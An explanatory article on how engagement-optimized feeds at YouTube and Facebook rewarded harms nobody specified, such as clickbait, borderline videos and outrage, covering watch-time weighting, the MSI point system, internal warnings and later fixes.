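# Engagement-Optimized Recommender Systems: Harms Nobody Specified and the Metrics That Rewarded Them

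## What is an engagement-optimized feed, and why call its harms neither designed nor accidental?

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items, such as videos or posts, for each user from a large pool. YouTube's home page, TikTok's "For You" page and the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram and X (formerly Twitter) all depend on one. On most of these services, the recommender favours items that the user will probably click, watch, like, comment on or reshare. These recorded actions are called engagement, and a feed that ranks items mainly by predicted engagement is an engagement-optimized feed.

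The older alternative is the chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Twitter and Instagram both moved to engagement ranking in 2016, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review by ten researchers from platforms, universities and a non-profit institute. Critics have since blamed engagement ranking for spreading misinformation, hardening political hostility and making teenagers unhappy. The evidence for these charges varies greatly in strength. The alleged cause is unusual because hardly any critics claim that engineers asked for misinformation, yet the software did not malfunction either.

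### From a thousand posts to one list

Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), three Facebook managers, explained their company's feed through an imaginary user, Juan, in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* While Juan was away, his friend Wei posted a photo of a cocker spaniel, another friend, Saanvi, posted a video of her morning run, and a cooking group added four sourdough recipes. When Juan opens the app, the software gathers these and everything else his friends, groups and pages have shared since his last visit. It adds older posts he never saw, and posts he did see that have since started a conversation among his friends. Each of Facebook's more than 2 billion users has over a thousand of these candidate posts.

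A lightweight model cuts the candidates to about 500 so that larger models have time to evaluate them. The larger models estimate how likely Juan is to like each post, comment on it, and so on. The software then combines the estimates for each post into one score and sorts the posts by it. If Juan often comments on Saanvi's posts and has engaged with more videos than photos, the video of her run ranks above the photo of the spaniel. A last pass separates posts of the same kind that would otherwise appear in a row. All of this takes about a second.

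Most large recommenders base the estimates on how similar users engaged with similar posts, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). Two users count as similar mainly if they have engaged with the same things. Narayanan roughly calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years generates a record of their behaviour on over half a million videos. Even with this much data, individual predictions are poor. Users engage with fewer than 1 in 100 recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5 in 100 on TikTok. The predictions are useful in bulk, for identifying posts that will be popular with large numbers of people.

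The step from estimates to score is no longer a secret. Twitter published its formula in 2023, the first major platform to do so, as Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*. In the notes to its latest code release, X (2026) lists fifteen actions whose probability the model predicts, from liking and replying to lingering on a post, muting its author or reporting it. The formula is short:

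score = sum, over all actions, of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Likes and reposts carry positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 0.5% chance of replying to it, and a 4% chance of liking post B and a 2% chance of replying to it. If a like and a reply both weigh 1, A scores 0.105 and B scores 0.06, so A goes on top. If a reply weighs 20, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.44, so B goes on top, even though whoever changed the weight had no opinion about either post.

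A recommender's ranking objective is the number it maximizes when it orders items. People wrote their preferences into older systems more directly. In Facebook's 2010 EdgeRank formula, engineers set the weights for types of content by hand, and a photo counted for more than plain text because somebody had decided it should. With learned prediction nobody makes that decision, and X now advertises the removal of "every single hand-engineered feature" from its feed. This matters for assigning blame, because if a feed fills up with quarrels, an investigator will not find a line of code written to promote them.

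### Why engagement

Facebook and YouTube sell advertising, so they earn more when people come back often and stay longer. These aims don't help software much in choosing which post to show next, because nobody can trace the effect of a single choice on next year's revenue. As Narayanan explains, engagement gives the software immediate feedback on every post, and engaged users are more likely to return and see more advertisements. Engagement is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that a firm optimizes in place of something harder to measure.

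Asking people what they value produces far less data than recording what they watch. YouTube's researchers wrote in 2016 that they trained their model on which videos people watched rather than on thumbs-up clicks or surveys, because they had orders of magnitude more viewing data. Financial incentives also influence which data a firm seeks. Edelson, in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, compares feeds with cars, saying that in both the business model shapes the design and the safest design is sometimes not the most profitable.

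Engagement works as a commercial proxy. Cunningham and colleagues collected results from platforms that gave some users a roughly chronological feed instead of the normal one. In 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the three months after the switch. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and a 2022 paper reported that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. These results show that a modern production feed holds attention much better than a newest-first list, but they don't isolate how much of the difference comes from engagement prediction. The normal feeds used many ingredients besides predicted engagement, and the chronological feeds usually kept some quality filters. The experiments also measured only viewers, not the people who post.

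Not every firm still describes its aim this way. YouTube now gives "long-term viewer satisfaction" as a goal of its recommender and uses surveys to estimate it. But a goal stated on a help page can differ from the metric used to rank videos.

### How a change gets into the feed

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish several things that "Facebook maximizes engagement" can mean. The company as a whole may pursue daily users or revenue. A team may have to show, over six to twelve months, that its work raised some figure compared with a holdout, a group of users who never received the new features. A single change has to pass a launch test, which typically runs for one or two weeks. The ranking software has its own objective, the weighted sum of predictions.

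Engineers test a change before launch with an A/B test. They turn it on for a random group of users, leave a comparable group alone, and compare clicks, views or visits between the two. If the chosen metric rises and nothing else looks bad, they release the change to everyone. Companies judge success on a larger scale in much the same way. When X published its new ranking code, its head of product pointed to rising time spent by new users, according to Social Media Today.

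A two-week test can be too short to show a change's lasting effect on engagement. When YouTube lowered the rank of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time (the minutes that users spend viewing) was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in the holdout group. An engineer who saw only the launch test would have had a reason to drop the change. At Facebook, sending more notifications had the opposite effect, raising engagement at first and lowering it over a year.

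Longer tests would catch cases like these, but not every harm. An A/B test compares users with other users, and Narayanan points out that some harms fall on both groups alike. If a feed makes a country's politics worse, people in the control group are affected too. Individual users don't always mind the harm, either, since someone who reads election falsehoods may enjoy them. A long series of small launches, each with good test results, can change a feed in ways that nobody planned and that none of the tests would have detected.

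### Three kinds of harm

A harm is designed when it is the system's aim or a means to that aim. Automated phishing is a clear example because the operator deceives victims to get their passwords and would look for a better deception if the current one stopped working.

An accidental harm comes from a malfunction or a chance event. In February 2025, some Instagram users found their short-video feeds full of gore and violence. Meta, Instagram's owner, apologized and said it had fixed an error, according to CBS News' *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content*. The company gave no details, so we have only its word that the harm was accidental. If its account is right, the harm ended with the repair, and nothing in the system tended to bring it back.

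A rewarded side effect falls between these two. It is a harm that nobody specified but that tends to raise the ranking objective. In a 2021 post on YouTube's blog, Cristos Goodrow, an engineer who had worked on its recommendations for over a decade, described what the company learned in 2011, when clicks were its main signal. In his example, a viewer looking for highlights of that year's Wimbledon match clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail promise footage, but finds a person in a bedroom talking about tennis. She goes back, clicks on the next video and finds another fan. The system counts each click as a success and shows the misleading thumbnail to more viewers. A speaker for the company later conceded, in Social Media Today's *YouTube Provides New Overview of How Its Video Recommendation Systems Work*, that optimizing for clicks and views may have encouraged sensational titles and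 thumbnails that left viewers unsatisfied.

YouTube never asked for misleading thumbnails, but its software promoted them while working as its engineers had built it to. Deleting one bad video would have changed little, because the same ranking score would have lifted the next one, and uploaders could see what worked. YouTube responded by adding watch time to its ranking signals in 2012.

Many websites carry ads with pictures of earwax or toenail fungus. Narayanan thinks the cause is almost certainly the optimization of click-through rates rather than malice. So few people click on any ad that if 0.1% click on a disgusting one, perhaps out of morbid curiosity, it counts as a success, and the calculation ignores people who leave the page in revulsion.

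The uploader with the Wimbledon thumbnail meant to mislead, so he designed the harm, but for YouTube it was a side effect that its ranking system rewarded. The label for a harm therefore depends on which party's actions it describes, and here that party is the firm that chose the ranking objective.

### Accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) identified the same gap in discussions of artificial intelligence. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, they observed that most discussions sorted risks into misuse, where people use a system unethically, and accident, where a system behaves in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. They argued that this leaves out technologies that do harm while they "behave just as intended", and proposed a third, structural perspective, which considers how a technology changes the incentives of the people around it and how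 existing incentives shape the technology.

One of their examples is Europe's railways, which on one prominent reading helped bring on the First World War because interlocking timetables forced states into quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization. Another is the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018, which looked like an accident but owed a good deal to incentives. Early commentary blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars while their unit was under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

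In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's categories of misuse, accident and structure, designed harm corresponds roughly to misuse and accidental harm to accident. The rewarded side effect is closest to structure, and they do ask whether a technology opens up "new trade-offs between private gain and public harm". It fits only partly, because their structural view starts from situations in which changing one actor's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. Competition for attention is somewhat like this, since a platform that gives up viewing time may lose it to a rival. But each company sets its own ranking objective and can change it.

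The choice of word also affects how people assign blame. In a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarked that "structural" suggests that no particular person or organization was in the wrong, whereas people readily call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Another participant placed negligent but unintended harms somewhere between accident and misuse. "Rewarded side effect" describes a mechanism and leaves the blame open. How much blame a firm deserves depends on what it knew, and the law has its own grades of fault for this.

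For any harm alleged against a feed, then, three questions need an answer from the record.

Code, launch documents and stated aims can all help show whether anyone specified the harm, though stated aims are the weakest evidence. When Facebook changed its ranking in 2018, its head of News Feed, Mosseri, promised more conversation among friends and family in *Bringing People Closer Together*, and said the company would keep demoting posts that goad people into commenting. His statements are evidence of how Facebook wanted the public to see its aims.

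**Did the metric reward the harm?** The companies disagree about this. In *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, Facebook's chief executive, Zuckerberg (2018), wrote that people engage more with content the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. Goodrow, writing for YouTube, denied having seen evidence that such "borderline" content is more engaging on average, and noted that flat-earth videos get far fewer views than others. But view counts depend on how often the recommender shows a video, and YouTube had been demoting such videos since 2019, so the counts do not settle the question. If the metric gave a harm no advantage, the harm may be an ordinary malfunction, or something users would have found under any ranking.

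**Did anyone learn of the harm and keep the metric?** The most important facts are when a test or internal study reached people with the power to change the objective, and what they did in the following months. A firm that did not know of the harm in the first year may well have known by the third, while still running the same software.

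## What did YouTube reward when it switched to watch time?

When YouTube started work on its recommender in 2008, the site ranked videos by popularity and showed everyone the same page of top videos. Few people watched them, Goodrow recalled in a 2021 post for YouTube, and most viewing came from searches or links on other sites. YouTube then added personalized recommendations. Until 2012, engineers designed these to produce views, so misleading thumbnails did well, as YouTube acknowledged in a post to video creators that year.

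In September 2011, seven months after joining the company, Goodrow emailed YouTube's leaders to propose that, other things being equal, the goal should be more watch time. The story comes from *Measure What Matters*, a 2018 book by the investor John Doerr. *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, a blogger's retelling, says that Goodrow needed six months to win the argument. Meanwhile, a Google engineer had built a recommendation engine that was expected to increase how many videos people viewed. In March 2012 YouTube launched a version that optimized watch time instead.

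Goodrow said views dropped by 20% immediately. ClickZ's *YouTube is "on pace to eclipse TV" thanks to savvy algorithm use* quotes Jack Nicas of the Wall Street Journal, who put the drop in clicks at nearly 20% and attributed part of it to people staying longer with each video. He reported that some executives and video makers objected. Their objections are understandable because YouTube's statistics for video makers gave more detail on views than on watch time, so a maker could see views fall by a fifth while people spent more time on the site.

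YouTube defended the change by arguing that people who watch more are happier with what they find. Its 2012 post also mentioned more opportunities to earn revenue. Both claims rest on watch time, which can't show whether viewers are better off or merely worth more to advertisers. Watch time rose immediately after the switch, and YouTube called the results "very positive". But a recommender rebuilt to raise watch time should raise it whether or not viewers are happier, so the increase mainly shows that the engineering worked.

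YouTube was optimizing for how much a video added to the whole viewing session, including whatever the viewer watched next. After the switch, some video makers shortened their videos so that a larger share of viewers would reach the end, and others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that they had misunderstood the goal.

### A billion hours a day

Later in 2012 YouTube's leaders set a company-wide goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. At the time, people were watching over 4 billion hours a month, or roughly 130 million a day. Optimistic forecasts put daily viewing in 2016 at 400 million hours, according to Nicas. The company broke the four-year goal into quarterly targets.

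When Susan Wojcicki became chief executive in 2014, YouTube was a third of the way to its goal. She told Doerr that people had thought the goal would "break the internet", but that she cheered them on because a clear, measurable objective would energize the staff. Bergen's (2019) Bloomberg investigation, *YouTube Executives Ignored Warnings, Letting Toxic Videos Run Rampant*, also carried in full by the Daily Herald, repeats her remarks and describes how the company rewrote its recommendation engine to serve the goal.

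YouTube reached a billion hours of daily watch time in October 2016. Goodrow announced this in *You know what's cool?*, noting that one person would need over 100,000 years to watch that much. He still described viewing time as the better guide to whether a viewer "really enjoyed" a video.

Bergen and Shaw (2019) reported in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* that YouTube used its company metrics to decide how to pay staff as well as how to build software. At a conference in March 2017, somebody asked Paul Covington, a senior Google engineer, how his team chose the target for its ranking code. He called it "kind of a product decision" and said that a separate division picked the metric and his team then increased it.

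### How the ranker turns clicks into minutes

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a system that YouTube began using in 2015. One neural network picks candidate videos for a viewer, and a second ranks them. The last step of the ranking network is a modified form of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no events.

The event here is a click. Each training example is an impression, meaning one occasion on which the site showed somebody a video's thumbnail. The network gives every impression a score, z, and e^z is its estimate of the odds of a click, which are the probability of a click divided by the probability of no click. If a video has N impressions and k of them lead to clicks, the odds that best fit the data are:

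odds = k / (N − k)

When clicks are rare, N − k is almost the same as N, and the odds are close to k/N, the click-through rate. A model trained this way would rank videos by how often people click on them, which would again favor misleading thumbnails.

The engineers fixed this by changing how much each example counts during training. An impression without a click keeps a weight of 1. An impression with a click gets a weight equal to the time that the viewer then spent watching. Someone who clicks and watches for ten minutes therefore counts as much as ten people who click and watch for one minute each. If T1 to Tk are the viewing times after the k clicks, the odds become:

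odds = (T1 + T2 + … + Tk) / (N − k)

Dividing the top and bottom by N separates this into two factors:

odds = (total viewing time / N) × 1 / (1 − k/N)

The first factor is the average viewing time per impression, with an ignored thumbnail counting as zero minutes. The second factor is close to 1 as long as clicks are rare. So although the model is still trained to predict clicks, the odds it learns are approximately the expected watch time. When someone opens YouTube, the software computes e^z for each candidate video and sorts the candidates by it.

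Suppose that the site shows each of two videos 1,000 times.

| | Clicks | Average viewing time after a click | Learned odds | Actual minutes per impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 50 | 1 minute | 50/950 ≈ 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Video B | 20 | 10 minutes | 200/980 ≈ 0.20 | 0.20 |

Video A draws more than twice as many clicks, but B ranks higher. If 80 people click on a thumbnail like the one in Goodrow's Wimbledon example and leave after six seconds, the video's odds are 8/920, or about 0.009, less than a twentieth of B's.

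*Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, a technical blog post, works through the algebra and tests it on simulated data. When one in a thousand impressions led to a click, the model's estimate was within a fraction of a percent of the true average. When one in two did, the model estimated 12.6, twice the true average of 6.3. The formula predicts this doubling, since 1/(1 − 0.5) is 2.

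Real click-through rates are low enough for the method to work with only a small error. YouTube's *Impressions & click-through-rate FAQs* reports that half of all channels and videos have a click-through rate between 2% and 10%. At 2% the learned odds overstate viewing time by about 2%, and at 10% by about 11%. This slightly favors videos with heavily clicked thumbnails, which can change the ranking when scores are close. Suppose two videos get 1,000 impressions each. One with 100 clicks and one minute of viewing per click scores 100/900, or 0.111. One with 20 clicks and 5.3 minutes per click scores 106/980, or 0.108, even though it earns more viewing time.

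The choice to count minutes matters much more. People tend to watch longer videos for more minutes whether or not they find them more interesting, so minutes are a biased measure of interest. Minutes also carry no information about why a viewer stayed, so ten minutes of a chemistry lesson have the same weight in training as ten minutes of a video promoting a false cancer cure.

The published ranker's objective was also narrower than the aim YouTube announced in 2012. Tubefilter (2017) quoted the paper's description of the final ranking objective as "generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression", which engineers kept adjusting based on A/B tests. This objective counts the minutes spent on the video itself but leaves out how much the video adds to the rest of the session, though the A/B tests may have captured some of that.

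### Warnings from staff

The 2016 paper discussed clickbait but, as Bergen pointed out, did not mention misinformation, political extremism or disturbing videos for children. Over twenty current and recent employees, most of them speaking anonymously, told him the company knew about these problems well before it changed its recommendations. Some engineers used the term "bad virality" for popular videos that were troubling but within the rules.

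The best-documented warning came from Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer at Google who let Bergen use his name. Before he left in 2016, he suggested that YouTube keep videos that came close to breaking its rules on the site but stop recommending them. The proposal went to the head of YouTube policy, and the company turned it down. In November 2016, three days after Donald Trump's election, an employee complained at the weekly staff meeting that outlets such as Breitbart and Infowars dominated the most-watched election videos. A person who was there said the complaint led to much discussion but no immediate policy change.

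In early 2018, after a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, a video that called the victims "crisis actors" spread through YouTube's trending page. Policy staff suggested limiting the page to vetted news sources, but management refused. Bergen's source didn't know why, but said that YouTube was trying to raise viewing of news at the time. Also in early 2018, an employee grouped videos popular with the "alt-right", a loose far-right movement, into an unofficial category and compared it with YouTube's official ones. This category's engagement was on par with that of music, sports and gaming.

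That last result is less conclusive than it sounds, because the employee chose which videos belonged in the category. The total also combined viewing from recommendations with viewing from searches and subscriptions, so it shows that the audience was large but not how much the recommender contributed. A person familiar with the executive team didn't recall seeing the exercise.

Bergen's reporting is better evidence of what the company knew. Zunger spoke on the record, and YouTube adopted much the same policy in 2019. One former executive told Bergen that lawyers had advised staff outside the moderation teams not to look for questionable videos, because knowing about them would weaken YouTube's legal position. The executive said the lawyers never put this in writing, and no document in Bergen's account confirms it.

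In October 2017, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, rejected a plan called Project Bean, under which YouTube would have pooled its revenue and paid video makers according to how many people watched and for how long, even if no ads ran on their videos. It was meant to help makers of material that advertisers avoided, such as sex education. One person involved thought the plan would probably have made the Infowars host Alex Jones one of the best-paid people on the site. Two people told Bergen that Pichai feared it would worsen "filter bubbles", in which people see mostly what they already believe, while another attributed the decision to the complexity of the payments.

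YouTube would not let Bergen interview its executives, but a spokeswoman disputed his account. She denied that Wojcicki neglected these problems or that the company put engagement above everything else. She said YouTube had spent the previous two years on solutions and had made more than 30 policy changes in 2018. Since 2017, she said, its recommendations had used a measure called "responsibility", which drew on millions of survey responses a week. YouTube would not explain the measure further. In response to the complaint about election videos, she said extreme content generally "does not perform well on the platform".

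Goodrow later made a similar argument, adding that viewers in surveys mostly disliked borderline videos and that outside studies had found no steering towards extreme content. But average performance is a poor test for a personalized system. A conspiracy video can bore most people and still hold a few devoted viewers for an hour at a time. A ranker that estimates each person's viewing time will rank the video high for those viewers and leave it off everyone else's lists. Both YouTube and its critics could therefore be right about the figures they cite.

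### Asking viewers what they thought

YouTube said it moved beyond watch time because people regret some of the time they spend watching. Goodrow gave the example of staying up late with random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube began asking viewers to rate a video they had watched from one to five stars. Its "valued watchtime" metric counts only viewing that earns four or five stars.

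Most people never answer a survey, so engineers trained a model to predict the rating each viewer would have given. They keep some real answers out of the training data to check the predictions.

An invented example shows how this can change the ranking. Video B from the table earns 0.20 minutes per impression, and suppose a third video, C, earns 0.14. If viewers would give four or five stars to only 30% of B's viewing time, B has 0.06 valued minutes per impression. If they would give those ratings to 80% of C's, C has 0.11 and ranks above B. YouTube has not published how it combines the ratings with its other signals, so the real calculation may be quite different.

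Surveys help with regret but work much less well against falsehoods, since, as Goodrow conceded, someone might be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. Bergen and Shaw reported the same weakness in April 2019, citing Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher who counted over 30 times as many likes as dislikes on the five latest videos of a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy. Hostile viewers can distort the signal in the other direction. Crowds of people clicked "dislike" on YouTube's own December 2018 review of the year to protest against the company's policies.

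YouTube was by then also looking for a better company metric. Bergen and Shaw described two that it had introduced in the previous two years. One counted all the time people spent on YouTube, including time spent on comments. The other, "quality watch time", was meant to identify videos that did something more constructive than hold attention. The company hadn't decided how to calculate quality, and it would not say whether it had dropped plain watch time. The new metrics also influenced search results, advertising and payments to video makers.

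### Demoting borderline videos

In January 2019 YouTube did what Zunger had suggested and announced that it would stop recommending "borderline" videos, such as claims that the moon landing was fake or that orange juice can cure cancer. Human evaluators use public guidelines to judge whether a video is inaccurate, deceptive, intolerant or potentially harmful, and medical experts help with health claims. A model learns from these judgments and labels videos across the whole site, and the recommender demotes those labeled borderline.

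Unlike the surveys, this repair leaves the ranking objective unchanged and overrides the result for a defined group of videos. Harmful videos that the definition misses are still ranked by the usual signals.

YouTube says the changes cut the watch time that borderline videos got from recommendations in the United States by 70%, not counting channels the viewer subscribed to. It says the changes had reached other countries by March 2021. The figure is plausible because YouTube controls its recommendations directly. If it is right, recommendations had previously led to more than three times as much viewing of these videos, and YouTube could have reduced that viewing earlier.

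The 70% figure is a limited measure of harm. YouTube defined the category, built the classifier and counted the minutes, and it did not publish the starting total needed to convert the percentage into hours. The figure also excludes viewing through searches, subscriptions and links on other sites. Goodrow wrote in 2021 that recommended borderline videos made up well under 1% of consumption and that the target was below 0.5% of all views. If watch time were proportional to views, 0.5% of a billion hours a day would still be 5 million hours.

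He also argued that YouTube had no commercial reason to keep such videos in circulation, since many advertisers refuse to appear beside them. Advertisers had begun boycotting the site in March 2017. After that, an extra hour of viewing could cost the company money if it was spent on videos that advertisers avoided, which gave YouTube a business reason to distrust watch time as a metric.

### From one objective to several

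Google's engineers published a new design for the ranker in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019). Its engagement objectives covered clicks and how much of the recommended video people watched, while its satisfaction objectives covered likes and viewers' ratings of recommendations. The system predicted these behaviours and combined the predictions into one final score for each video.

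One network had to make all these predictions even though they sometimes conflict, as when people watch a video to the end and then give it one star. The engineers built it from several smaller networks called experts. For each objective, a separate component learns how much weight to give each expert. This lets the predictions of likes and clicks share what they have in common and differ elsewhere.

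Zhao and colleagues also addressed a flaw in the training data. People click on a video partly because it is at the top of the list, so a model that learns from those clicks will keep putting it there. The engineers added a small separate network that takes the video's position as input and absorbs its effect, so that the main network learns more about what viewers like. They reported substantial improvements in live use but did not publish the exact objective, so an outsider can't tell from the paper how many minutes of viewing one dissatisfied rating offsets. Elfrink (2019) also noticed this omission in *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video*.

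By 2024 engineers no longer tuned the combining formula as a separate step. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system trained by reinforcement learning to combine the predictions. YouTube launched it on the page where people watch videos, then on the home page and in Shorts, its short-video feed. Its main reward is "user satisfaction on watches", which it maximizes while keeping other, unnamed objectives above set levels.

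YouTube's public wording has changed in the same direction. The goals on its help page are long-term satisfaction and helping people find videos they want to watch. How long people watch is still one of the signals, along with likes, comments, dismissals and survey answers. Social Media Today reported that Alves, who explains the system to video makers for YouTube, told them the company maximizes satisfaction "so viewers keep coming back". By that account, YouTube values satisfaction at least partly because it predicts future visits. According to *YouTube Satisfaction Signals*, a page by the vendor OutlierKit, YouTube has never published the weight of each signal.

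## What did Facebook change in January 2018, and what did its own staff find?

Facebook also meant to keep its ranking weights confidential, but Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on its civic integrity team, secretly copied internal documents before leaving in May 2021. She took more than 1,300, according to *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues. The Wall Street Journal published the first articles based on them that September. Haugen's lawyers gave Congress a redacted set, which 17 news organizations obtained, and Gizmodo later published several batches of the documents.

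Most of what outsiders know about Facebook's 2018 ranking change comes from the parts of these documents that journalists chose to report. The articles often give a researcher's conclusion without the sample size or the size of the effect. Gizmodo withheld two parts of Facebook's own series of notes on the new metric because they contained sensitive information. Haugen was also making a case against Facebook. Her lawyers alleged to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company had misled investors about the change, as CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* reported. Many publishers had also lost traffic because of the change.

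### The announcement and the memos

On January 11, 2018, Facebook announced that News Feed, its main feed, would favor posts that friends were likely to discuss and show less from publishers and businesses. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, the Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz, reports that Zuckerberg cited research finding that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook and presented this as a sacrifice that would be good for users and the business in the long run.

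Staff discussed another reason for the change in memos and training videos. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and for years people had been writing fewer posts of their own, such as a paragraph and a photo when a dog dies. Employees feared that users might eventually leave. They "never really figured out why metrics declined", a data scientist wrote in 2020, but they concluded that professional video had probably contributed.

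The two reasons are compatible, and an employee in one training video gave both, saying that Facebook had an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But Facebook counted comments and reshares every day and had no such count of how close people felt to their friends. Its metric therefore tracked the falling numbers much more directly than it tracked well-being.

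The announcement also included advice for publishers. Mosseri wrote that Pages (the public profiles of businesses, publishers and politicians) would lose less reach if their posts started conversations between friends. He added that live videos drew six times as many interactions as ordinary ones.

### The point system

Facebook called its new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Managers used it to measure success, and the ranking software used it to decide which posts to show first. For CNN, Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, took the launch weights from an internal note dated December 21, 2017:

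- A like earned 1 point.
- A reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry", earned 5 points, as did a reshare without added text.
- A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30 points. It needed at least five different words or similar units of text, though a photo or video was enough in a message or reshare.

An ordinary comment earned 15 points, according to CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*. Replies to event invitations earned 15 points according to CNN and CBS but 30 according to the Journal.

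Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on the relationship between the two people, using 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

Here is an invented example that leaves the multipliers out and treats every comment as significant.

| | Family photo | Quarrelsome post |
|---|---|---|
| Likes (1 point) | 200 → 200 | 40 → 40 |
| "Angry" reactions (5 points) | 0 → 0 | 60 → 300 |
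| Comments (30 points) | 10 → 300 | 40 → 1,200 |
| Total | 500 | 1,540 |

The quarrelsome post earns three times as many points even though fewer people responded to it. Most of its lead comes from comments, and a long insult counts as much as a long congratulation. The actual feed ranked posts by predicted interactions, but the software learned to make those predictions from totals like these.

The multipliers could reverse the order. Suppose only close friends responded to the family photo and their responses counted in full. If strangers wrote everything under the quarrelsome post, it would fall to 462 points and rank just below the photo. If members of the same group wrote it all, the post would still have 770 points. The multipliers therefore protected somewhat against fights between strangers, but much less against fights among people who knew each other.

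Facebook chose the weights in a little over a month. It asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, and this finding helped staff set the multipliers. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared because they saw a reshare as a matter between the sharer and the sharer's friends, but a plain reshare still counted as much as five likes.

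Staff also analyzed experiments in which some posts received a few more likes and others a few more comments, to estimate how many more posts people would write after each kind of feedback. So the weights partly reflected which interactions encouraged posting, whose decline had worried the company. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told Metz that the surveys apparently never asked about the content of posts or comments. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that the company had done significant research and tested several versions before launch. She said MSI was no "sea change", because the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares.

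### What the tests and surveys found

The change mostly worked by Facebook's commercial measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests from August 2018, time spent on the platform was down, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the fall in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved.

According to an even more favorable research note from November 2019, MSI increased interactions, daily users and revenue during 2018, as well as the time people spent looking at their News Feeds. The two accounts may cover different months, or total time on Facebook may have fallen while time in the feed rose. Neither article gives figures that would show which explanation is right.

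The gains were uneven, and in April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. They proposed to make up the loss by relying less on MSI and recommending more video. By the end of September they had identified 11 countries for a mix of MSI and video, even though the change was meant to reduce video. Facebook took much longer to adjust the metric when staff reported misinformation and hostility.

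Users were less pleased than the engagement figures suggested. Facebook's data scientists surveyed them repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. Hagey and Horwitz don't say how many, or whether users who still had the old ranking were any happier, so the result is only a warning sign. A memo also recorded that people found posts from close connections more meaningful and trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances. The friends-and-family part of the plan seems to have done some good, while the trouble came from the reward for comments and reshares.

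In a December 2019 memo quoted by CBS, a researcher wrote that many of the things that generate engagement leave users "divided and depressed". Some users commented on a post to express dislike, unaware that their comments would lead the software to show them more like it. The researcher added that users had told Facebook what they wanted to see more of and that the company had ignored them for "business reasons".

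Facebook had introduced MSI to discourage passive viewing, but the metric could also count against changes that fitted that purpose. One researcher tried turning off video autoplay in the feed, hoping that people would write more posts of their own. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* that the researcher thought this might be good for well-being but would be difficult to launch widely, because it immediately lowered MSI and shortened visits.

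### Complaints from publishers and parties

In the fall of 2018, Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official. BuzzFeed had published a list of things that almost all white people are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race or attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He had a stake in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year.

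Facebook's staff checked part of his claim. In a November 2018 memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?", a researcher reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts drew more negative comments. The pattern also appeared in an analysis of 13 other popular publishers and domains. This is better evidence than one company's complaint, but it is a correlation, and subjects that annoy people may also make them curious. The finding supports the claim that publishers could profit from hostility, but the reported results don't include a comparison with earlier years, so they don't establish that the new ranking created the opportunity.

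Political parties said they had changed what they published. Two Facebook researchers collected their complaints in an April 2019 report. The social media staff of one unnamed Polish party estimated that the new ranking had shifted their posts from half positive and half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents but ended up using them because they drew the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

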